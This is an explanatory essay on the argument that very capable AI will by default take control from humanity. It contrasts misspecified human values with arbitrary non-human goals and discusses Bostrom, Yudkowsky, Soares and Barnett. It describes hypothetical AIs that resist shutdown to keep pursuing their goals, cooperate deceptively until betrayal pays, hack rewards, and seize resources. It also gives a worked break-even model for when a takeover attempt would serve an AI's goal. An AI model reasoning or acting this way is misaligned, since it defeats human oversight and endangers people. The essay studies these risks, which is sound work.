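# AI catastrophe by default: does the argument need misspecified human values, or only a non-human goal?

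## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The argument for AI catastrophe by default is about AI systems much more capable than people. Its proponents think that if developers build such systems with current methods, and no further safety effort succeeds, the systems will probably take control of the future from humanity, causing extinction or something comparably bad. Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The argument has two versions, which differ over what goes wrong with the AI's goals, and writers often combine them.

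The two versions of the argument differ in how much it would matter if an AI understood human values perfectly, meaning only that it could predict how people would judge any outcome. In the misspecified-values version, catastrophe comes from an objective that states or captures human values wrongly, and an AI with perfect understanding could at least help to correct it. In the arbitrary-goal version, catastrophe requires only that the AI's goal is not a human one. Perfect understanding would then change little, because an AI can predict how people would judge an outcome and still pursue a different goal.

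### The skeleton that both versions share

Writers cut the argument into different numbers of steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six, one of them a premise about the strong incentives to build such systems. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gets by with three. The common core comes to five:

1. People build AI systems that are goal-directed and more capable than humans.
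2. The goals of at least some of these systems differ from human goals.
3. Goals of that kind give a system reason to take control of resources, and of the people who might get in its way.
4. The systems are capable enough to succeed.
5. The result is a catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page by Grace and two co-authors, calls a system "goal-directed" if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. The system need not feel anything. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which aims at checkmate without desiring it, in the sense that it picks the moves that best fit a plan ending in checkmate. Developers have a commercial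 reason to build goal-directed systems. Grace points out that a customer can give such a system an objective and leave the planning to it, whereas a system without goals still needs a person to decide what to do next.

Critics have attacked all five premises, but the two versions of the argument differ only in premise 2, which explains how an AI comes to have goals other than ours.

In the misspecified-values version, developers try to give the system a human purpose but specify it incorrectly. The system then pursues the faulty objective very competently and sacrifices whatever the objective left out. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reproduces a much-quoted illustration from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living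 human being, because mass medical trials are the fastest route to a cure. The people meant no harm, but their request left out most of what people care about.

In the arbitrary-goal version, the system ends up with a non-human goal however well anyone stated human values, and it may fully understand those values. Almost any such goal is enough for the argument, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said in a 2024 remark quoted by AI Impacts that the danger comes from competent AI, "not from AI that tried to help and made a mistake". Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and put the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". On this view, even an admirable-sounding goal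 gives no protection. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a superintelligence that cares about truth above all else. They say it would be lethal because happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

Grace's outline puts different versions of the argument under one premise about bad goals. The premise includes the claim that nobody knows how to give a machine human goals, and that goals slightly different from human ones would be worth almost nothing (the claim of value fragility). It also includes the claim that even if humanity found acceptable goals, machine learning would generally produce systems with other ones. Either claim could be true without the other, and different evidence bears on each.

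In an informal test, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. One chat is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that an AI would take requests literally and miss what they leave unsaid. It has almost no bearing on the arbitrary-goal version of the argument, because a system with quite different goals could understand the question just as well and give the same reply.

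### Final goals, instrumental goals and two theses about them

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve a final goal. Few people value a completed tax return in itself, yet most file one because, as Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will*, filing avoids trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

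Bostrom's paper states two theses about such goals. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Similarly, an accountant can use the same skills for a hospital or a fraudster, and becoming better at accounting does not settle which of them to work for. Bostrom's own, more extreme examples are of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi indefinitely.

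Bostrom compares the orthogonality thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a system could understand human values perfectly and still not be moved to act on them, because even a complete and correct theory of those values would be a set of beliefs. The thesis does not depend on Hume being right, however. Bostrom argues that even if objective moral facts exist, and anyone who fully grasped them would feel bound to act on them, a system might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully.

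The orthogonality thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. Bostrom allows small exceptions to this (a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long), and he accepts that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare. He adds that one which values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build, but that is an engineering claim that orthogonality does not establish. The claim was more natural in 2012, when one could still picture programmers writing a goal into a machine by hand, than it is for systems that learn from human writing.

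The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few instrumental goals serve most final goals, so that many different agents are likely to pursue them. Money is the familiar case: someone saving for a house and someone raising funds for a charity both have a use for it. Omohundro had presented the idea in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in 2007 and published the next year. His favourite case is a chess robot. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, a piece of logic that, Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports, his nine-year-old nephew explains to friends without difficulty. Nobody has to give the robot a wish to survive. Bostrom's list of convergent goals has five entries:

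- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals
- improving one's own reasoning
- better technology
- more resources

His statement of the thesis combines two claims. The first is that these things would help with most final goals, and the second is that intelligent agents will therefore tend to pursue them. Thorstad disputes the step from the first claim to the second.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows how the theses work together. Suppose that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, since power helps achieve most of those goals. If orthogonality holds, making a system more intelligent does not by itself guarantee that its goals won't lead it to seek power. A conclusion about risk also requires what Tarsney calls alignment difficulty, the claim that it is hard to give an AI the values its developers want, or at least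 hard to be confident of having done so before the system goes into use. He thinks it is unclear whether this claim is true.

Good behaviour by an AI is ambiguous evidence of its goal for the same reason. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If destroying humanity would come to yield more, the system would change its behaviour at once while keeping the same goal. An excellent understanding of people would be useful to such a system as a means to that goal.

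### What developers specify and what training produces

Both theses take an agent's goal as given, but for actual AI systems the argument must also consider where the goal comes from. This part of the argument depends on a distinction between the specified objective and the learned goal. The specified objective is the reward, instruction or written standard that developers use to train or direct a system. The learned goal is what the trained system actually pursues. The two can differ because developers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line.

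A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts those numbers to make the network better at predicting text across an enormous body of human writing. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, including what people approve of and object to. Developers then fine-tune it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) models this stage on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the system's answers, developers train a reward function on those judgements, and further training adjusts the network towards answers that the function scores highly. Developers have since added training on tasks that a program can mark, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Nobody enters a goal at any stage. The training rewards behaviour, and any goal the system acquires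 is whatever the adjustments happen to produce.

The objective that developers specify can fail to match what they want. Reward hacking is when an AI scores well on the specified objective in a way its designers did not want. Ngo and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the human judges as if it were grasping the ball.

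A system can also learn a different goal from the one its developers specified. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a learned goal matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always sensible. When the experimenters provided more keys than boxes, the agent still competently collected keys it had no boxes for. The reward was correct throughout, so a better statement of what the experimenters wanted would not have helped.

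Reward hacking corresponds only roughly to the misspecified-values version of the argument, and goal misgeneralisation only roughly to the arbitrary-goal version. Karnofsky's essay describes a model in training that could be following either of two rules: answer honestly, or work out what the judge believes and say that. The rules score equally well when the judge is right, but the second scores better when the judge is mistaken. Here a flaw in the specified objective (human judges make errors) pushes the system towards a learned goal, high ratings, that no one would consider a human value. The example also complicates the hope that understanding will solve the problem, because the better a system understands its judge, the more it gains from the dishonest rule. Ngo and colleagues similarly argue that if a system evaluates its plans by a biased standard, a more accurate picture of the world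 can make matters worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

### What "by default" means

Here, "by default" means that developers use current methods and make no further successful effort to prevent catastrophe. Omohundro describes his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Ngo and colleagues write of what AI could learn "without substantial effort to prevent it". AI Impacts makes this condition a formal assumption called "inaction", explaining that the argument is meant to inform decisions about whether to make such efforts and implies nothing about how likely people are to make them.

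Current methods already include a good deal of safety work. Feedback training exists largely to make models helpful and harmless, so the default case for a language model is a system that has been through it. Ngo and colleagues argue that this training would encourage some of the problems they fear. The word "succeeds" also means that a company that works hard on safety and fails is still in the default case.

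Someone can accept the argument without thinking that doom is certain. Carlsmith, who sets out the case at length, put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, regard losing control of superhuman AI as the default outcome of building it, according to Hiscott (2025) in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The two positions differ more in tone than in logic, because they answer different questions. Carlsmith's figure is an overall estimate that accounts for the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070 and the chance that developers make them safe. The book's claim is about what happens if somebody does build them. A person could believe that catastrophe is very likely by default and still expect people to prevent it.

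## What the argument's authors wrote, and the dispute over it

The texts that made the argument famous mostly date from 2003 to 2017, before people could ask a language model whether it is acceptable to blow up a building to get someone out. Once they could, some readers concluded that the argument had failed, because it had seemed to predict that machines would miss the obvious. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI answered that they had never predicted this. The dispute is partly about what they wrote, and their texts contain both versions of the argument.

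### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that they use a wheelchair and that their elderly mother is inside a burning building. They own an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to make an outcome more likely by resetting time when something else happens. For example, if the pump resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

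The owner has to describe the wish in terms the pump's scanners can measure, because the pump cannot process requests in English. The owner holds up a photograph of the mother, has the pump match it to her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which scores very well by that measure. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and its makers have made futures in which the owner presses the button extremely unlikely. This is meant to rule out anything the owner would badly regret. However, a burning beam kills the owner before they can reach the button, and the safeguard does not rule out this future because the button is never pressed.

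If the owner tries again and forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new patch prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible, because the owner wants much more than any patch mentions. They want their mother alive, but also healthy, untraumatised and in touch with her family. They would let the family dog die to save her, though they would rather not. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it is smaller than "an entire human morality". He thinks people overlook how much they have left out because a human rescuer would never think of a plan such as blowing up the building.

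Taken alone, the story illustrates the misspecified-values version, because the owner enters a faulty objective and the pump achieves exactly that. The pump has no mind, so it can neither misunderstand its owner nor pick up a goal of its own. Yudkowsky's conclusion goes further. He writes that the only safe genie is one that shares all its user's criteria for judging outcomes. A genie could know those criteria perfectly without sharing them, and the arbitrary-goal version depends on that possibility.

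### Left-out variables and a flooded workshop

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, stated the problem with wishes mathematically. If a system is optimising a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible.

For example, suppose a city has 100 units of money to divide between roads and hospitals, and a planning program scores each plan by traffic speed alone. If more road spending always means faster traffic, the highest-scoring plan gives roads 100 and hospitals nothing. The score doesn't penalize hospital spending, but money spent on hospitals can't be spent on roads. Russell's "often" matters because a variable that doesn't compete with the objective for anything may stay where it was. Researchers have since tried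 to prove when his claim holds.

Russell had human error in mind. In a longer passage from the same period, he assumes that a human designer specifies the system's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, and he describes the system as seeking resources to succeed at its "assigned task". But his mathematical point does not depend on who chose the objective. If training left an AI with a goal that nobody had specified, that goal would also omit most of what people care about, and the AI would have the same reason to sacrifice those things.

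Soares quoted Russell's passage in a 2017 talk at Google, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His own example came from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom floods the workshop. Soares treats the broom as a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score. Its scoring rule contains much less than Mickey's preferences do:

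| Outcome | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Cauldron empty | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop flooded | no term | −10 |
| The result is funny | no term | +0.2 |
| Someone dies | no term | −1,000,000 |

The missing terms, which are the same as Russell's left-out variables, are the first of two problems that Soares describes. The other comes from maximising an expected score. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, if it has resources to spare it can raise its expected score slightly by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks, so a job that seems to have an end doesn't have one.

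Soares called the flood "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. He had borrowed the theme from *AI Alignment*, an earlier MIRI talk in which Yudkowsky uses the same scoring rule and remarks on how harmless it looks compared with a sweeping command to prevent all harm to humans.

Two other remarks by Soares fit the arbitrary-goal version better. He warned that parts of a large system might optimise their own objectives, such as memory use, in which case a safe objective for the whole system might not help. He also said that he could not build a smarter-than-human AI that maximised the amount of diamond in the universe, however large a computer he had. Diamond is a far simpler target than human welfare, so if nobody knows how to make an AI pursue even that, the complexity of human values cannot be the whole difficulty.

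### The genie that knows

The slogan most often attached to the arbitrary-goal version is "The genie knows, but doesn't care", the title of a 2013 essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. Bensinger was answering an objection that critics still raise. Suppose someone asks an AI to maximise human pleasure and it plans to put everybody on a dopamine drip. According to the objection, a machine too stupid to see that people didn't mean this would be too stupid to threaten anyone.

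Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would see the difference, but argued that its goals would be set earlier. Programmers would have to write goals into a "seed", an early AI that later rewrites itself into something far more capable, before they or the seed understood human values well. By the time the AI did understand them, it would already be acting on its original goals, and it would have no reason to replace those goals unless they gave it one. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes his statement that the programmers' imperfect understanding "remains the causal basis of the fully-grown superintelligence's actions".

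Bensinger's essay has the most famous title associated with the arbitrary-goal version, but it describes a misspecified objective: the AI cares about the objective it received, not the one its programmers intended. This makes the two versions harder to separate than they first appear. An AI that understood what its programmers intended would help them repair a faulty objective only if it had a motive to help, and on Bensinger's account the faulty objective might not supply one.

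In the 2010s, readers were already distinguishing between an AI knowing what people want and caring about it. In a discussion under the post *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one reader explained that, in Yudkowsky's view of the dopamine case, the AI would listen to people's protests and fully understand that its programmers now considered the goal a mistake. It would still pursue the goal, because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers wanted.

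### From paperclips to squiggles

The paperclip maximiser is the best-known example in the literature. In the popular telling, somebody carelessly instructs an AI to make paperclips and it converts the planet into them. The early source usually cited for the example, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), contains no such instruction. Bostrom uses paperclips twice, first as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have, without explaining how it came to have that goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a goal system and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips.

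Nobody in either passage asks for paperclips. The first passage fits the arbitrary-goal version of the argument, while the second is closer to the misspecified-values version. Shortly after the second passage, Bostrom warns readers to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

Yudkowsky has a claim to the example too. In a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making paperclips, but did not explain where its goal came from. LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, has a wiki entry called *Paperclip maximizer*. An old version credits Bostrom with the example. The edit history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site, shows that editors later credited conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky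 alone.

In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that the popular reading of the paperclip example was a misunderstanding and that its lesson was "false and not valuable". On his account, the developers are aiming for some useful goal other than making paperclips, but training produces an AI with a different goal that nobody planned. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be making a tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip. The shape matters only because people would see no value in a universe full of such things. LessWrong's wiki editors therefore renamed the example, and *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* now explains that many readers had thought it was about an AI that was told to make paperclips.

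The entry's historical note at first gave the unplanned goal as the example's originally intended lesson. Editors later changed the note to report what Yudkowsky "has since stated". The later wording is better because the messages and papers of 2003 are compatible with his later account of the original meaning but do not contain it.

Yudkowsky's complaint surprised people who thought they understood the subject. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* reports finding the popular reading in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and in well-known introductions to AI risk, and asks why everyone used the example if it was wrong. One reader wondered why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to object to the misreading. Whatever he had meant, many people learned the misspecified-values version of the argument from the paperclip example, so it is unsurprising that they took well-behaved language models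 as evidence against the argument.

### Barnett's case

Matthew Barnett made the most careful form of that criticism in October 2023, in the post that quotes Bensinger's essay. He rejects the crude form, agreeing that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values and that its writers had always seen getting AI to care about them as an extra difficulty. His criticism concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem, by which he means the problem of obtaining an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person would.

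An AI that understands human values does not automatically provide such a function, because it might lie when people consult it, or refuse to answer. What Barnett has in mind is a source of judgements that people can inspect and use. He argues that MIRI expected this to be hard to get, and he cites its own texts:

- Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that human preferences are often contradictory, and that safely extracting them from a model of a human "would be no easy task".
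- MIRI's 2017 technical agenda described writing out its operators' full intentions in machine-readable form as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".
- Arbital, a reference site that carried much of MIRI's thinking, named the complexity of human value as a central difficulty in value identification.
- In the cauldron talk, Soares said that the serious question was how to ensure "that the objectives we've specified are correct".

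Barnett then turned to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones. It also tended to do what its users intended, even when their literal words meant something else. He concluded that GPT-4 was on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as a human. People could soon describe an outcome to such a model and treat its judgment as the value function, though this proposal has its own problems. He argued that MIRI had expected both obtaining the function and getting an AI to care about it to be hard, and that it should become somewhat more optimistic now that the first looked easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

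A defender of MIRI could reply that average human judgement was never good enough, and that a safe superintelligence would need something closer to perfect moral insight. Barnett thinks the Outcome Pump essay rules this out, because Yudkowsky describes the complexity there as that of all the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. Barnett also points to Yudkowsky's later statement that by alignment he means only getting an AI that will almost certainly not kill everyone, rather than one that matches human values exactly.

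Barnett suggests that MIRI might have expected specification to be so hard because its writers thought machines would master language only just before reaching general intelligence, too late for anyone to use the skill to make them safe. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded another commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected language ability like GPT-4's so early, and he says this changes some of their models of AI.

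### The reply: predictions and preferences

Yudkowsky replies that critics have confused what an AI can predict with what it prefers. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of the Outcome Pump essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of their shortest complete description. This complexity matters, he wrote, because it determines how much someone has to get into an AI's preferences. He said he had never claimed in the essay that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict, and he pointed out that its central example was not an AI.

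In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky supposed, for illustration, that a description of what people want might take 13,333 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. He said that any figure between a hundred bits and a billion would leave "approximately the same problem". The essay concerns how much information an AI's preferences must contain, and it leaves open whether people could simply type in the 13,333 answers by hand. The difficulty of putting that information into the AI is a separate step in the larger argument.

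On this view, GPT-4 showed progress in predicting human preferences, but the problem was getting an AI to share them. A model can answer questions about the burning building just by predicting what people would say. Yudkowsky says that if someone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could do that, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes". He compares the gap between prediction and preference to Hume's gap between statements of fact ("is") and statements about what should be done ("ought"). Elsewhere he compares progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need good bearings if anyone could build one, but a lack of good bearings was never the reason nobody could.

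Bensinger argued that preferences are harder to get right than predictions. An AI that reasons badly about economics will make bad forecasts, and the same fault will probably damage its work in other subjects, so training that rewards success will tend to remove it. An AI that does not value human welfare need not be any worse at economics or astrophysics, so good values do not come with general competence and someone has to instil them deliberately. Bensinger considered it hard to instil any particular preference, and thought complexity multiplied the difficulty because an intricate preference leaves more to get wrong.

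Critics answered that developers can do the correcting themselves. If they reward a model for considerate behaviour and penalise its lapses, the model is under pressure to act well, just as it is to predict well. Bensinger responded that this pressure acts on behaviour. An AI like Bostrom's pi calculator, which cooperates only to calculate more digits, would earn the same rewards as an AI that wants what its developers want. The example does not show that training often produces such an AI.

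### How far each side is right

Yudkowsky is right about his own narrow historical claim. Bensinger wrote in 2013 about an AI that understands everything and is still dangerous. The 2017 technical agenda says, in a passage that Barnett himself reproduces, that a system clever enough to work out its operators' intended goals might still not pursue them. It compares such a system to humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

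But Barnett had not accused anyone of denying this, so the note of May 2024 does not address his criticism. He has good evidence that MIRI treated specification as a serious problem in its own right. Soares named the missing terms as the first difficulty with the broom and called the result realistic. An audience in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that advanced AI would cause harm, such as flooding a workshop, because nobody had managed to tell it what to avoid. Current language models make that particular expectation look wrong.

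The argument depends on how training selects goals, which the bits estimate cannot settle. A hundred bits, the bottom of Yudkowsky's range, can distinguish about 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities, so a process that picked goals at random would almost never hit a chosen one. It would miss a simple goal such as making diamond almost as surely as it would miss human welfare. If training does not pick goals at random, the number of bits is a poor measure of how hard a goal is to instill, because developers routinely train networks to compute functions far more complicated than 13,333 bits could describe.

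Several people who replied to Yudkowsky's comment argued that he was also describing the evidence too narrowly. Models trained to follow instructions usually carry them out as intended, which is more than predicting what a person would want. One of them asked what would count against his view, and whether it would be enough for a model to match the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, generally carry out instructions as intended, and let its users shut it down. This is a fair question. If the trouble is supposed to begin only in systems more capable than any that exist, proponents of the argument should say roughly at what level, because otherwise no amount of good behaviour could count against it.

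Another reply was more hopeful because AI systems have come to understand human values before becoming powerful enough to kill everyone. People used to worry that the power would come first, and that an AI could not care about human values until it understood them. Developers can now aim training at those values while their systems are still fairly weak. The programmers in Bensinger's story could not do this, because they had to finish writing the goals before the machine could understand them. The reply conceded that a system might meet the training target through deception rather than by caring about human values.

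The misspecified-values version has therefore lost most of its force where it assumed that people would have to write out their values by hand. It keeps some where developers train on flawed human judgements, as with the claw that only appeared to grasp the ball. GPT-4's understanding of ethics barely weakens the arbitrary-goal version, but the old texts do little to support that version either, because its truth depends on what training does. They do show that its proponents held it before language models existed, which answers the charge that they invented it afterwards as an excuse.

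When interpreting surveys of researchers, it also matters which version of the argument they were judging. AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers about Russell's version, in which a designer specifies an objective and leaves something out. A researcher who calls that an important problem accepts the concern about incomplete objectives, but may have no opinion on goals that nobody specified. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts measured their familiarity with instrumental convergence, an idea that both versions use. Familiarity isn't the same as agreement, since a researcher who has never heard the term can still find Russell's point about left-out variables convincing.

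## The reasoning from an arbitrary goal to catastrophe

The arbitrary-goal version of the argument says that if training produces a very capable AI whose goal has nothing to do with people, catastrophe will probably follow without any further mistake. Whether training is likely to produce such an AI is a separate question. Bostrom gave the arbitrary-goal argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which expanded on his 2012 paper. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, quotes the book's claim that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Yudkowsky and Soares reason in much the same way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

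### From a goal to a takeover

The argument starts from instrumental convergence, particularly the usefulness of resources. Bostrom argues that advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and that expansion would take very little effort. An AI that could build one self-replicating spacecraft would need to build only that one, because its copies could settle much of the universe. Even resources of slight value would therefore be worth acquiring.

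People are an obstacle because they use land and energy that the AI could use. A shortage can bring two parties into conflict even when their goals look compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they are probably in conflict if either project might fail for lack of energy.

People might also interfere. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, considers an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who blocks the ball is an obstacle, like a wall, and so is a person who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might build a second superintelligence that competes with the first. Since the first AI can't control when this happens, they think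 it might have to act early.

The next step is that nothing in the AI's goal counts against harming people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that an AI that loved symmetry would be no safer for people than their example of a superintelligence that loves truth. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into more symmetrical objects. Even if it admired human bodies, it could get more of them by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the clones using few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to egg farming, where hens live better only if somebody with some power cares about them at least a little.

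Finally, the AI has to be powerful enough to overcome resistance. Bostrom's strongest conclusions are about what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals or opposition.

A simple comparison shows how these steps work together. Let *C* be how well the AI's goal turns out if the AI coexists with people, *W* how well it turns out if the AI tries to take control and wins, and *L* how well it turns out if the AI tries and loses. If the chance of winning is *p*, trying serves the goal better when

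*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*.

The break-even chance of winning is therefore (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*). Some invented numbers show how much it varies:

| Goal and situation | *C* | *W* | *L* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| The same goal, when people will probably switch the AI off | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
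| Easily satisfied and almost certain to succeed anyway | 99 | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Easily satisfied, but with an even chance that people stop it first | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Finished before a takeover could help | 100 | 100 | 0 | None: winning gains nothing |

This comparison does not include human values. Including them would mean subtracting a further amount, *H*, from the value of trying, to represent how much the AI minds the harm to people. In the arbitrary-goal version, *H* is zero even if nobody has misspecified human values. Giving the AI a better understanding of people would not increase *H*, though it would probably improve the AI's chance of winning.

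### Goals that seem to escape

Proponents usually write "almost any goal" rather than "any goal" because, as the table shows, some goals give an AI little or no reason to take over.

An AI with a short-lived goal may have little reason to gather resources. Grace points out that a person who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in chess. Bostrom bases his argument for self-preservation on a goal that extends some way into the future. How short a goal must be to be safe depends on how fast the AI could act, since a goal that lasts a month is no protection against an AI that could take control in a week. Grace also doubts that companies have much reason to train AIs with very long-term goals, because people seldom plan a hundred years ahead. But people often plan several years ahead, and that might be long enough for an AI to take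 control.

Other goals are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to score its behaviour highly. Developers could easily grant that wish, and the AI would then have less reason to work against them. Redwood does not expect this approach to keep working once AIs become vastly more powerful.

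Even a modest goal can become demanding, however, as filling a cauldron did for Soares's broom. Bostrom's example is an AI that has made the 32 paperclips it wanted and keeps using resources to check them. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an AI that maximises its chance of success will continue as long as checking has no significant downside and it has no better option. This depends on the AI being a maximiser, since one that needed to be only 99.9% sure would have no reason to keep checking after reaching that level.

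In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an AI's disposition to stop at "good enough" is unstable, because an AI that wants a good-enough result with little effort could get one by building a second AI that does not stop. This shows that such an AI could accept a dangerous plan, but not that it would choose one. If a few simple actions would also be good enough, it has no particular reason to build a powerful helper.

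An AI whose goal concerns only one place may still have a reason to expand beyond it. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use the rest of the universe to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet, and to build defences around it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* about an AI that cares only that a particular car stays red. It could always check the paint again or build another barrier against anyone who might repaint the car. These benefits are small, so they give an AI a reason to expand only if expansion takes almost no resources and carries almost no risk. For a weaker AI, a local goal would usually be a reason not to expand.

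The reasoning fails most clearly for a goal about the agent's own conduct. Grace describes a machine that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Its designer might choose the reflexes so that the house gets tidied, but the machine does not search for new ways to tidy it, so it has no reason to seek power. A goal of this kind can be completely non-human and still harmless.

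However, the risk from a conduct goal depends on its exact content. An AI whose goal is to answer honestly whenever it is asked a question has no reason to avoid being switched off, but one whose goal is to give as many honest answers as possible does, because the number of answers is an outcome it could increase by surviving and securing a supply of questions. A rule of conduct also restricts only the behavior it covers, so an AI with a rule against lying and a separate, open-ended goal could try to take control without lying.

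Even if an AI has a harmless goal, people may be safe only from that AI. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody, so the company calls it a failure and builds another. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, he and Soares add that competition works against lazy AIs because customers want their requests carried out thoroughly. But this does not make every commercial goal open-ended. Grace observes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI might prefer the same.

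With these goals set aside, the argument still applies to an AI that meets the following conditions:

- At least one of its goals is about outcomes in the world and not only its own conduct.
- That goal extends far enough into the future for a takeover to pay off.
- More resources, safety or certainty would keep improving the outcome, by enough to justify the cost and risk of getting them.
- The AI looks for effective plans and acts on them fairly consistently.
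- It would probably win.
- Nothing else it values counts strongly enough against harming people or taking control from them.

Only the last condition involves human values, and it requires only that the AI lack them. The arbitrary-goal version therefore assumes far less than a story in which someone words a wish badly, but it still assumes more than a non-human goal.

### Thorstad's three claims

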